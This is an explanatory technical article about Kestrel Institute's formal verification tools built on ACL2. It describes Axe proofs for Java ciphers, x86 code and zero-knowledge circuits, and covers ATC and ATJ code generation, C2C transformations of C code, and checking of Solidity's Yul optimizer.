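Smith applied Axe to Java code from Sun Microsystems and from Bouncy Castle, an open-source library, and compared most of it with specifications he wrote in ACL2. AES took 24 proofs, which covered encryption and decryption for three key lengths in each of four implementations. Smith also verified DES, Triple DES, Blowfish and RC2 from both sources, and RC6 and Skipjack from Bouncy Castle. These are all block ciphers, which encrypt fixed-size blocks, so Axe could unroll every loop.

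The fastest of the AES implementations replaces many logical operations with lookups in eight precomputed tables and does two rounds in each pass through the loop. For encryption with a 128-bit key, the combined DAG had 20,611 nodes after bit-blasting, and Axe found 3,684 groups of probably equal nodes. It called STP 1,152 times and finished the proof in 83 seconds. RC6 uses 32-bit multiplication, which makes it hard for solvers, but rewriting alone completed the proof in under a second. The Blowfish proofs took several hours each.

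The human effort is hard to estimate because Smith was building Axe during most of this work. The Skipjack proof, done once Axe's main features were in place, was meant to measure that effort. One person learned the cipher, wrote and debugged the specification, and completed the proof in under three hours. This is only one cipher, and Axe was already tuned to similar ones, but the time compares well with what a manual proof would take.

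Smith also verified Bouncy Castle's implementations of RC4, which encrypts messages of any length, and of the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. The table shows how much harder the proofs became without a fixed message length.

| Algorithm | 4,096-bit message | Any message that fits in a Java array |
|---|---|---|
| RC4 | Under 5 minutes | About 17 minutes, fully automatic |
| MD5 | 282 seconds | Several days, with hints from the user |
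| SHA-1 | 873 seconds | Proved, with hints from the user |

For the proofs in the last column, Axe runs both programs on test inputs and looks for relationships between their loop variables. If one counter goes 0, 1, 2 while the other goes 2, 1, 0, their sum never changes, and Axe can try to prove that by induction. Axe can also restructure loops. The RC4 specification generates the whole stream of random-looking bytes before combining it with the message, whereas the Java code does both in a single loop, so Axe merged the specification's two loops into one. MD5 was harder because the Java code pads the end of the message separately, which led to 64 cases. Smith also changed a `>` in the MD5 code to `>=` to simplify the hints, so the general MD5 theorem is about a slightly modified version of the code that Bouncy Castle distributed.

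Smith's *Axe*, the slides for the dissertation defence, reports that the block cipher proofs found no bugs. This is unsurprising for widely used code, and it doesn't show how well Axe helps a user track down an error. The theorems cover only the outputs, so a verified implementation could still leak its key through its running time, and the cipher itself could be weak.

Kestrel Institute's overview page, *Axe*, traces the work to a 2008 paper on block ciphers by Smith and his adviser, David Dill. By 2018 Smith's list also included the SHA-2 family and RIPEMD-160, for messages of particular lengths.

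### Machine code

To support another machine, Axe needs a parser for that machine's program files, a formal model of the machine, and rules for simplifying machine states. The rest of the toolkit stays much the same. *Using Axe to Reason About Binary Code* (Smith, 2017) describes a prototype x86 lifter that reads Mac and Windows program files. In one example, an optimised C routine counts the 1s in a 64-bit number by a method that is far from obviously correct. Axe lifted the compiled code in about a second. It then took a few minutes to prove the code equal to a simple bit-by-bit count for all 2^64 inputs, with STP doing most of the proof.

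Another example was TEA, a small block cipher, which Axe verified by rewriting alone in 0.23 seconds. Machine code lacks Java's protection between objects in memory, so the theorem needed extra assumptions, such as that the cipher's inputs do not overlap with the program's code or its return address. Any program that calls the routine must meet these assumptions for the theorem to apply.

In 2017 the x86 lifter could handle loops only by unrolling them, but Smith's 2018 slides also mention lifting x86 code with loops that it could not unroll. More recently, Kestrel has extended Axe to RISC-V and ARM. A mailing from Kaufmann (2025) includes Smith's December 2025 changes to the RISC-V unroller, and Smith (2026), in *[acl2/acl2] 52bc2d*, lists further changes to the RISC-V and x86 unrollers from February 2026. Smith was working on an ARM version in August. These changes to the tools give little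 idea of how large a program the new versions can handle.

ACL2 (2023) also lists a formal unit tester for Java among that year's additions to Axe. An ordinary unit test runs code on a few chosen inputs. As its name suggests, a formal unit tester presumably tries to prove that a test passes on every input, which would let programmers state properties in Java instead of ACL2. ACL2's 2025 list mentions major improvements to several formal unit testers.

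### Circuits for zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that it knows a secret with some property, such as a number that hashes to a given value, without revealing the secret. The parties have to express the property as an arithmetic circuit, a set of equations that use only addition and multiplication modulo a large prime. A common format is R1CS (rank-1 constraint systems), where each equation sets the product of two linear expressions equal to a third. If the equations allow a solution that they shouldn't, someone may be able to "prove" knowledge of a secret that lacks the property.

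For example, if `x` and `y` are single bits, this constraint makes `z` their XOR:

```
(2x)(y) = (x + y - z)
```

In ACL2, an R1CS is a data structure, with a function that defines when a set of values satisfies it. Axe's lifter unfolds that function until only equations remain. The prover then solves an equation for one variable, giving, for example, `z = x + y - 2xy`, and substitutes the result everywhere else. Once `x` and `y` are known to be bits, a rule can replace the formula with XOR. ACL2's *Verifying an R1CS using the Axe toolkit* describes several rounds of solving and substitution, after which each output is usually an expression in terms of the inputs alone. The user's main job is to choose the rules for each stage.

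A circuit is correct if it is both sound and complete. It is sound if every solution satisfies the specification, and complete if every case the specification allows has a solution. Soundness alone is not enough, because a circuit with no solutions is trivially sound. Completeness is harder to prove because someone has to supply values for the circuit's internal variables.

In *Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (2023), Coglio, McCarthy and Smith report using Axe to prove soundness, and sometimes completeness, for parts of the Ethereum circuit Semaphore and of the cryptocurrency Zcash. They also proved the soundness of a complete circuit that Aleo's snarkVM generated for the BLAKE2s hash function. That proof took several person-days to develop and several hours to run. snarkVM builds the circuit from small, meaningful components but outputs one long list of equations, so Axe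 has to find the components again. Optimisations that blend components can make that impossible.

Coglio and colleagues therefore turned to a second method, without Axe. They rebuilt the components as ACL2 functions, proved each one correct and reused those proofs for larger circuits. They found two bugs in snarkVM this way. The circuit for converting a number into bits did not require the bits to represent a number below the prime, so 0 could be converted to either all zeros or the bits of the prime. The square-root circuit accepted both the positive and the negative root. Aleo fixed both bugs before its main blockchain launched.

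### Finding code online and proving it correct

DerivationMiner, which ran from 2014 to 2018, tested whether programmers could safely reuse code from large online repositories. The Kestrel team searched for Java code that seemed to do a given job and then tried to prove that it did. If the loops could be unrolled, Axe usually handled the whole proof. Otherwise, the team lifted the loops into recursive functions and used APT to transform both the specification and the lifted code until the two matched. The theorems from these steps formed a chain from the specification to the code. The team used this method on the line-drawing algorithm from the APT examples.

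The TEA cipher shows why a derivation can be better than unrolling. One version of the program counts its loop up and the other counts down, a difference that `isodata` can reconcile. Connecting the specification to code found online took 11 proved steps, which show how the two are related as well as proving them equal.

A larger example used MAVLink, a protocol for sending messages to and from drones. The team found a project that generates Java code for the protocol, wrapped it in a suitable interface and verified 119 message types. A small tool wrote all the proof commands in under a second, and the proofs took about two hours to run. The team left out 30 other types, mostly because the code did not support them or had the wrong data types for them, or because version 1.0 of the protocol did not allow their numbers (13 types).

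The team also built a verified program that turns a Bitcoin public key into an address. It combines two hash functions from Bouncy Castle with an encoding routine from another project. Axe verified the hash functions by unrolling them, an APT derivation covered the encoding routine, and Axe combined the results. Kestrel Institute reports several dozen derivations of existing code in total but gives no success rate, and the team chose many of the examples itself.

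### What a user of Axe has to trust

Axe offers less protection against errors than APT, whose results ACL2 checks. Almost all of Axe's rewrite rules are proved theorems, but Smith said in 2017 that the rewriter and the x86 lifter did not produce proofs and that users had to trust Axe. A bug in the code that applies the rules could therefore produce a false result. Smith's 2018 list of possible future work included proofs that ACL2 could check.

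The original Axe passed its induction proofs to ACL2 but handled most of the reasoning inside them itself. It also let users skip some termination proofs. The loop transformation it used for RC4 had a general proof of correctness but no check on each use.

The trusted base also includes STP, the SAT solver it uses, and the code that translates Axe's queries for STP. If STP wrongly reported that two nodes were equal, Axe would merge them. By 2023 Kestrel had proved some theorems about the translation, which reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

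The parser and the machine model also have to be right. In 2018 the JVM model covered nearly all of the roughly 200 bytecode instructions, but it did not fully support floating-point arithmetic or threads that share memory. For circuits, the equations must also be exported from the program that generates them. Coglio and colleagues warn that an error in the export could lead them to verify a different circuit from the real one.

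Kestrel has recently begun using AI to review some of this code. Smith (2026), in *[acl2/acl2] f95653*, lists two resulting commits from 7 April. One made "improvements" to five Axe files, including code shared by the rewriters and code that calls STP, though the only change described is a new spelling for an option. The other fixed an issue in the JVM model's instructions file. Smith doesn't name the AI or explain the issue in the log, so it is unclear whether the issue could have affected any proof.

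## ATC: generating C code with a proof, and transforming existing code

An APT derivation ends in an ACL2 function, which runs as Lisp, but embedded systems and device drivers often need C. ATC (ACL2 To C) generates C code from ACL2 functions, along with a proof that the two give the same results. ACL2 checks the proof, but the user still has to trust the part of ATC that writes the C code to a file. Kestrel also has a Java generator, ATJ, which produces no proofs, and a newer toolkit for transforming existing C code.

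### One C function, represented two ways

The example in ACL2's *ATC tutorial* is a C function `f` with three `int` parameters, `x`, `y` and `z`. It contains a single statement:

```
return (x + y) * (z - 3);
```

A shallow embedding represents `f` directly as an ACL2 function. The notes after the semicolons are comments:

```
(defun |f| (|x| |y| |z|)
  (declare (xargs :guard ...))     ; types and limits of the inputs
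  (mul-sint-sint                   ; the product of
    (add-sint-sint |x| |y|)        ; x + y and
    (sub-sint-sint |z| (sint-dec-const 3))))   ; z - 3
```

Here `add-sint-sint` models C's `+` on two signed `int` values, and `sint-dec-const` models a decimal constant. C's conversion rules depend on the types of both operands, so in 2022 Kestrel's library had 1,640 of these functions for arithmetic, comparisons and bit operations. The vertical bars keep the names in lower case.

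A deep embedding represents the same program as a data structure. In simplified notation, the returned expression is this tree:

```
binary(*, binary(+, ident(x), ident(y)),
          binary(-, ident(z), const(3)))
```

An interpreter written in ACL2 takes the tree and the values of the variables and computes the result. This interpreter is the main part of Kestrel's formal model of C. With a deep embedding, a theorem can be about the C program itself, not just about an ACL2 function that resembles it.

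ATC uses both. The user supplies the shallow form, ATC turns it into a tree, and the correctness theorem connects the two.

Most provers' code generators imitate the prover's language in the target language, which can make the output slow or hard to read. ATC accepts only ACL2 code that already mirrors C code, and generates that C code. Coglio (2022) argues in *A Proof-Generating C Code Generator for ACL2 Based on a Shallow Embedding* that this gives the user exact control over the C code. Such ACL2 code is awkward to write by hand, so Coglio expects users to derive it with APT, and Kestrel has developed some transformations for this purpose.

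### Ruling out overflow

In C, adding two `int` values is undefined if the true sum doesn't fit in an `int`. With 32-bit integers, if `x` and `y` are both 2^30, their sum is 2^31, which is too large by one. In Java, the sum would wrap around to a negative number, but the C standard allows any behaviour, and compilers optimise code assuming that signed overflow never happens.

The guard of `add-sint-sint` requires the sum to fit, and ATC accepts only functions whose guards ACL2 has verified, so the guard of `f` has to restrict its inputs. In the tutorial, `x`, `y` and `z` must each be between −10 and 10. Then `x + y` is between −20 and 20, `z - 3` is between −13 and 7, and the product is between −260 and 260, so nothing can overflow. The input with `x` and `y` equal to 2^30 violates the guard, so the correctness theorem doesn't apply to it.

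The generated C function does not check these limits, so whoever writes C code that calls `f` is responsible for not passing it an out-of-range value such as 2^30. The tutorial recommends validating outside data in one function before passing it to internal functions like `f`.

### What ATC does

1. ATC checks that each ACL2 function has verified guards and fits the accepted subset. It reads the parameter types from the guard and works out the return type from the body.
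2. It builds the syntax tree of the C program and stores it as a named constant in ACL2.
3. It generates a theorem that the tree is well formed, meaning that types match, variables have declarations, and so on. ACL2 proves this by running a checker on the tree.
4. It generates a correctness theorem for each C function.
5. It prints the tree to a `.c` file.

According to ACL2's *ATC tutorial*, ATC writes the C file only after ACL2 has accepted the theorems, so if a proof fails, there is no file. However, the user can switch proofs off.

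Workshop slides by Coglio give the correctness theorem for `f`. In ordinary notation, it reads:

```
if    s is a computation state,
      limit is at least some number calculated by ATC,
and   x, y and z satisfy the guard of f,
then  exec-fun("f", [x, y, z], s, program, limit) = (f(x, y, z), s)
```

`exec-fun` is the part of the interpreter that runs a C function. The state `s` contains the variables and memory, so the theorem also shows that `f` leaves them unchanged. The interpreter needs the limit because C programs can run forever, whereas ACL2 accepts only functions that terminate. It counts down from the limit and returns an error if the count reaches zero. Since the theorem holds for every large enough limit, it also implies that the C function terminates.

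The interpreter also returns an error for undefined behaviour, such as signed overflow or an out-of-bounds array access. The ACL2 function never returns such an error, so the equality rules out undefined behaviour for every input that satisfies the guard.

### How the proof runs

ACL2 proves the theorem by symbolic execution, much as Axe lifts bytecode, but with ACL2's own rewriter doing the work. In outline, the left side of the equation goes through these forms:

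```
exec-fun("f", [x, y, z], ...)
exec( (x + y) * (z - 3) )
mul( exec(x + y), exec(z - 3) )
mul( add(x, y), sub(z, 3) )
```

The last line is the body of the ACL2 function, so the two sides match. At each operation, the interpreter has a branch that returns an error if the result is out of range. ACL2 can discard that branch because it has already verified the guards.

A C loop corresponds to a recursive ACL2 function. The paper's example computes a factorial with unsigned integers. It sets `r` to 1, runs this loop and then returns `r`:

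```
while (n != 0U) { r = r * n; n = n - 1U; }
```

In ordinary notation, the ACL2 function for the loop is

```
loop(n, r) = if n != 0 then loop(n-1, r*n) else (n, r)
```

This is the form that APT's `tailrec` produces. ACL2 proves by induction that the C loop and the recursive function change `n` and `r` in the same way. It then uses that theorem as a rewrite rule in the proof for the whole C function. ACL2 uses theorems about C functions in the same way when it proves theorems about their callers.

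Unsigned arithmetic in C wraps around by definition, so this example needs no limit on `n`. But with 32-bit integers, the program returns 1,932,053,504 for 13 instead of the true factorial, 6,227,020,800. ATC's theorem is still true because the ACL2 function wraps around too. To show that the program computes true factorials, the user would need a separate proof that assumes `n` is at most 12.

Some of these proofs take ACL2 less than a tenth of a second, while others take several minutes. Coglio attributes the slow ones mainly to conditionals, which split the proof into cases, so ten `if` statements in a row can create 1,024 paths. In 2022 he planned to have ATC generate smaller theorems for individual statements and expressions. Work on the theorems continued in 2026. Coglio (2026), in *[acl2/acl2] 14dbcd* lists a February change that makes the expressions for the limit easier to read.

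### Arrays that must not overlap

ACL2 functions can't modify an array, so they return a new one, while the C code receives a pointer to the array and overwrites it in place. The ACL2 and C code give the same results as long as the ACL2 code never uses the old array after an update, and ATC's restrictions on the ACL2 code ensure this.

A separate problem arises when two pointers refer to the same array. For example, a function might take arrays `a` and `b`, write 1 to `a[0]` and return `b[0]`. In ACL2, changing `a` has no effect on `b`, so the function returns the old value of `b[0]`. In C, a caller could pass the same array twice, and the function would return 1. The correctness theorem therefore assumes that all the arrays are at different addresses, and the calling code must ensure this.

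### Which parts of C it supports

The table summarises the C that ATC can generate according to ACL2's *Atc*, the reference page in the manual.

| | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Signed and unsigned `char`, `short`, `int`, `long` and `long long` | Floating point, `_Bool`, plain `char` |
| Data | One-dimensional integer arrays, structures, global variables, pointers as parameters | Local arrays, functions that return pointers |
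| Control | `if`, `while`, calls to functions earlier in the list | Recursion, `for`, `switch`, `goto` |
| Files | One source file, with an optional header | Programs generated as several source files |

ATC has added support for structures, global variables and headers since the 2022 paper. Some of the gaps are easy to work around; for example, any `for` loop can be written as a `while` loop. Linked data structures are harder to handle. Coglio expected that code in which several pointers lead to the same data would need ACL2 functions that pass an explicit graph of the sharing from one to the next.

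Coglio reports that Kestrel was using ATC in a growing number of applications, but doesn't describe them.

### What lies outside the theorem

The theorem is about a tree in a formal model, so three things stand between it and the running program.

The first is the model of C. People wrote it from the C standard, which is in English, and they could have misread it. The model also fixes details that the standard leaves open, such as the sizes of the integer types. In 2022 Coglio had not yet proved that a program that passes the model's static checks never causes a type error when the interpreter runs it. He thought such a proof would be a major validation of the model.

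ATC's printer, which turns the tree into text, must also be correct. It leaves out unnecessary parentheses, so it must follow operator precedence. If it wrongly printed the example as `x + y * z - 3`, the theorem about the tree would still be true, but with inputs 3, −2 and 8 the compiled program would return −16 instead of 5.

Finally, the C compiler has to translate the file correctly. A verified compiler such as CompCert could ensure this. CompCert compiles C to assembly, and its developers proved once that the output behaves like the source. ATC translates ACL2 to C and generates a separate proof for each output. The two tools complement each other because CompCert's guarantee applies only to programs without undefined behaviour, and ATC's theorem establishes that the generated C has none. However, their definitions of C would have to agree.

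### ATJ: Java without a proof

ATJ accepts a much larger part of ACL2 than ATC does. *A Simple Java Code Generator for ACL2 Based on a Deep Embedding* (Coglio 2018) describes the first version, which uses an ACL2 interpreter written in Java. The generated code builds a representation of each ACL2 function and passes it to the interpreter. This is a deep embedding in the opposite direction, of ACL2 in Java. Coglio kept the design simple to reduce the chance of errors, but this made it considerably slower. Computing the 40th Fibonacci number by plain recursion took 127 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds in ACL2. Java was faster for very large factorials, because nearly all the time went on multiplying huge numbers.

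The later version translates each ACL2 function into a Java method, and turns tail recursion into loops. Coglio (2022), in *A Complex Java Code Generator for ACL2 Based on a Shallow Embedding*, compares the two approaches on a parser that reads grammars of data formats and languages. These are the average times in seconds for 100 runs of the parser:

| Grammar | ACL2 | Java, direct | Java, interpreted |
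|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.03 | 0.12 | 7.2 |
| IMAP (email access) | 0.34 | 1.03 | 72.1 |
| Java syntax | 0.51 | 1.65 | 117.0 |

Direct translation is about 3 to 4 times slower than ACL2, and the interpreter is another 60 to 80 times slower. Much of the gap between direct translation and ACL2 comes from arithmetic. ACL2's integers have no size limit, but Lisp handles small ones with single machine instructions, while the Java code uses a slower class for integers of any size.

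Neither version generates proofs. ATJ can instead generate tests that compare the Java results with ACL2's on inputs the user chooses. These tests can catch mistakes in ATJ, but the user must still trust its translation on all other inputs. ATJ also partly supports ATC's approach, using ACL2 code that mirrors Java types and operations. Coglio planned to add proofs.

Kestrel has used ATJ for cryptographic functions and for aircraft safety monitors, which check components that rely on machine learning. One project Coglio cites involved an aircraft that steers itself while taxiing. It is hard to prove that a neural network always behaves safely, but a monitor that detects when the system leaves safe limits can be a much smaller program and thus a more realistic target for proof. With ATJ, such a proof would cover the monitor's ACL2 code but not its translation to Java.

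### Transforming C code that already exists

Kestrel's C2C (C To C) toolkit transforms existing C programs. It first has to parse real C, which is harder than generating a small subset of it. For example, `a * b;` multiplies two numbers if `a` is a variable, but declares a pointer called `b` if `a` is the name of a type. Kestrel's parser keeps both readings, and a second tool picks the right one from the surrounding code. A validator then partially checks types and the scope of names, and a printer turns the syntax tree back into text.

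According to Coglio and colleagues, these tools cover all of C's syntax after preprocessing, and many GCC compiler extensions. Preprocessing expands macros and inserts header files. In 2025 the library called an external preprocessor. By February 2026 the repository contained one written in ACL2, with tests based on examples from the C standard.

The 2025 list of transformations includes the following:

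- **Constant propagation** replaces a variable with its value where that value is known. After `n = 4`, the expression `n * x` becomes `4 * x`.
- **Specialization** makes a version of a function for a fixed value of one of its parameters.
- **Function splitting** divides a function into two, with the first calling the second.
- **Structure splitting** divides the members of one structure between two.

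The toolkit can also simplify some expressions and, since early 2026, attach section attributes, which tell the compiler where in the compiled file to put a function or variable.

C2C generates proofs for only a subset of C, so the user has to trust the transformation outside that subset. Kestrel Institute's *C2C* explains that the proofs use the same model of C as ATC, and that this model defines the behaviour of much less of the language than the parser can read.

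The subset has been growing. One obstacle is that C often doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression. In `g() + h()`, either call may come first, and the result can depend on the order if both change the same variable. The 2022 model avoided the problem by allowing side effects only where the order is fixed. On 30 November 2025, Coglio (2025) extended C2C's proofs to `while` loops whose tests have side effects. A mailing from Kaufmann includes another of Coglio's changes from that period, which extends the model to expressions with side effects such as `g() && h()`. These are easier to model than additions because C always evaluates the left side first.

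A related commit on 2 December changed both the proof generator and the expression simplifier, but none of the files for splitting functions or structures, so proof support for those larger transformations may be less advanced.

The model can also support proofs about handwritten C without any transformation. In April 2026, Coglio was working on an example based on a safe version of `strcpy`, C's function for copying strings.

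### Checking a compiler without changing it

The Yul work by Coglio and McCarthy applies formal models to a compiler that Kestrel doesn't control. The Solidity compiler translates a contract into an intermediate language called Yul, optimises it there, and then translates the result into bytecode for the Ethereum Virtual Machine. Most of the difficult work is therefore done in a language that is simpler than Solidity and more structured than bytecode.

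The three transformations that Coglio and McCarthy modelled are:

- `ForLoopInitRewriter` moves the initialization of a `for` loop in front of the loop.
- `DeadCodeEliminator` removes code that follows a `break`, `continue` or `leave` statement in the same block.
- `Disambiguator` renames variables and functions so that no name occurs twice. If two blocks each declare a variable `a`, one of them might become `a1`.

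Besides the theorem about dead code, they proved that the half of `Disambiguator` that handles variables preserves a program's behaviour. They also proved that Yul programs that pass the static checks never cause an error in the model's interpreter, except by reaching its artificial limit. Coglio had wanted a theorem of this kind for C.

The compiler is a large C++ program, so proving its code correct would be a huge task. Adding proof generation to it would also be impractical for outsiders. Coglio and McCarthy propose to check its output instead:

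1. Define a test T(x, y) in ACL2 that holds if y is a valid result of transforming x.
2. Prove once that if T(x, y) holds, then y behaves like x.
3. Each time the compiler runs the transformation, export the code before and after, convert both versions to ACL2 trees a and b, and check T(a, b).

If the check succeeds, the general theorem gives a proof that this particular output is correct. If a bug in the compiler changed the program's behaviour, the check would fail. The test for `Disambiguator` accepts any consistent renaming that makes the names unique, so the compiler's developers could choose `a_2` instead of `a1` without affecting the proof.

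As of 2025, the conversion to ACL2 existed but the automatic check did not. The approach also covers only the steps from Yul to Yul, not the translations into and out of it. The most serious gap was that the model left out almost all of the features specific to Ethereum. Even addition is missing, because it is a built-in function of the Ethereum version of Yul and not part of the core language. Coglio and McCarthy thought it was feasible to add the missing features and verify the remaining transformations, but that it would take significant effort.
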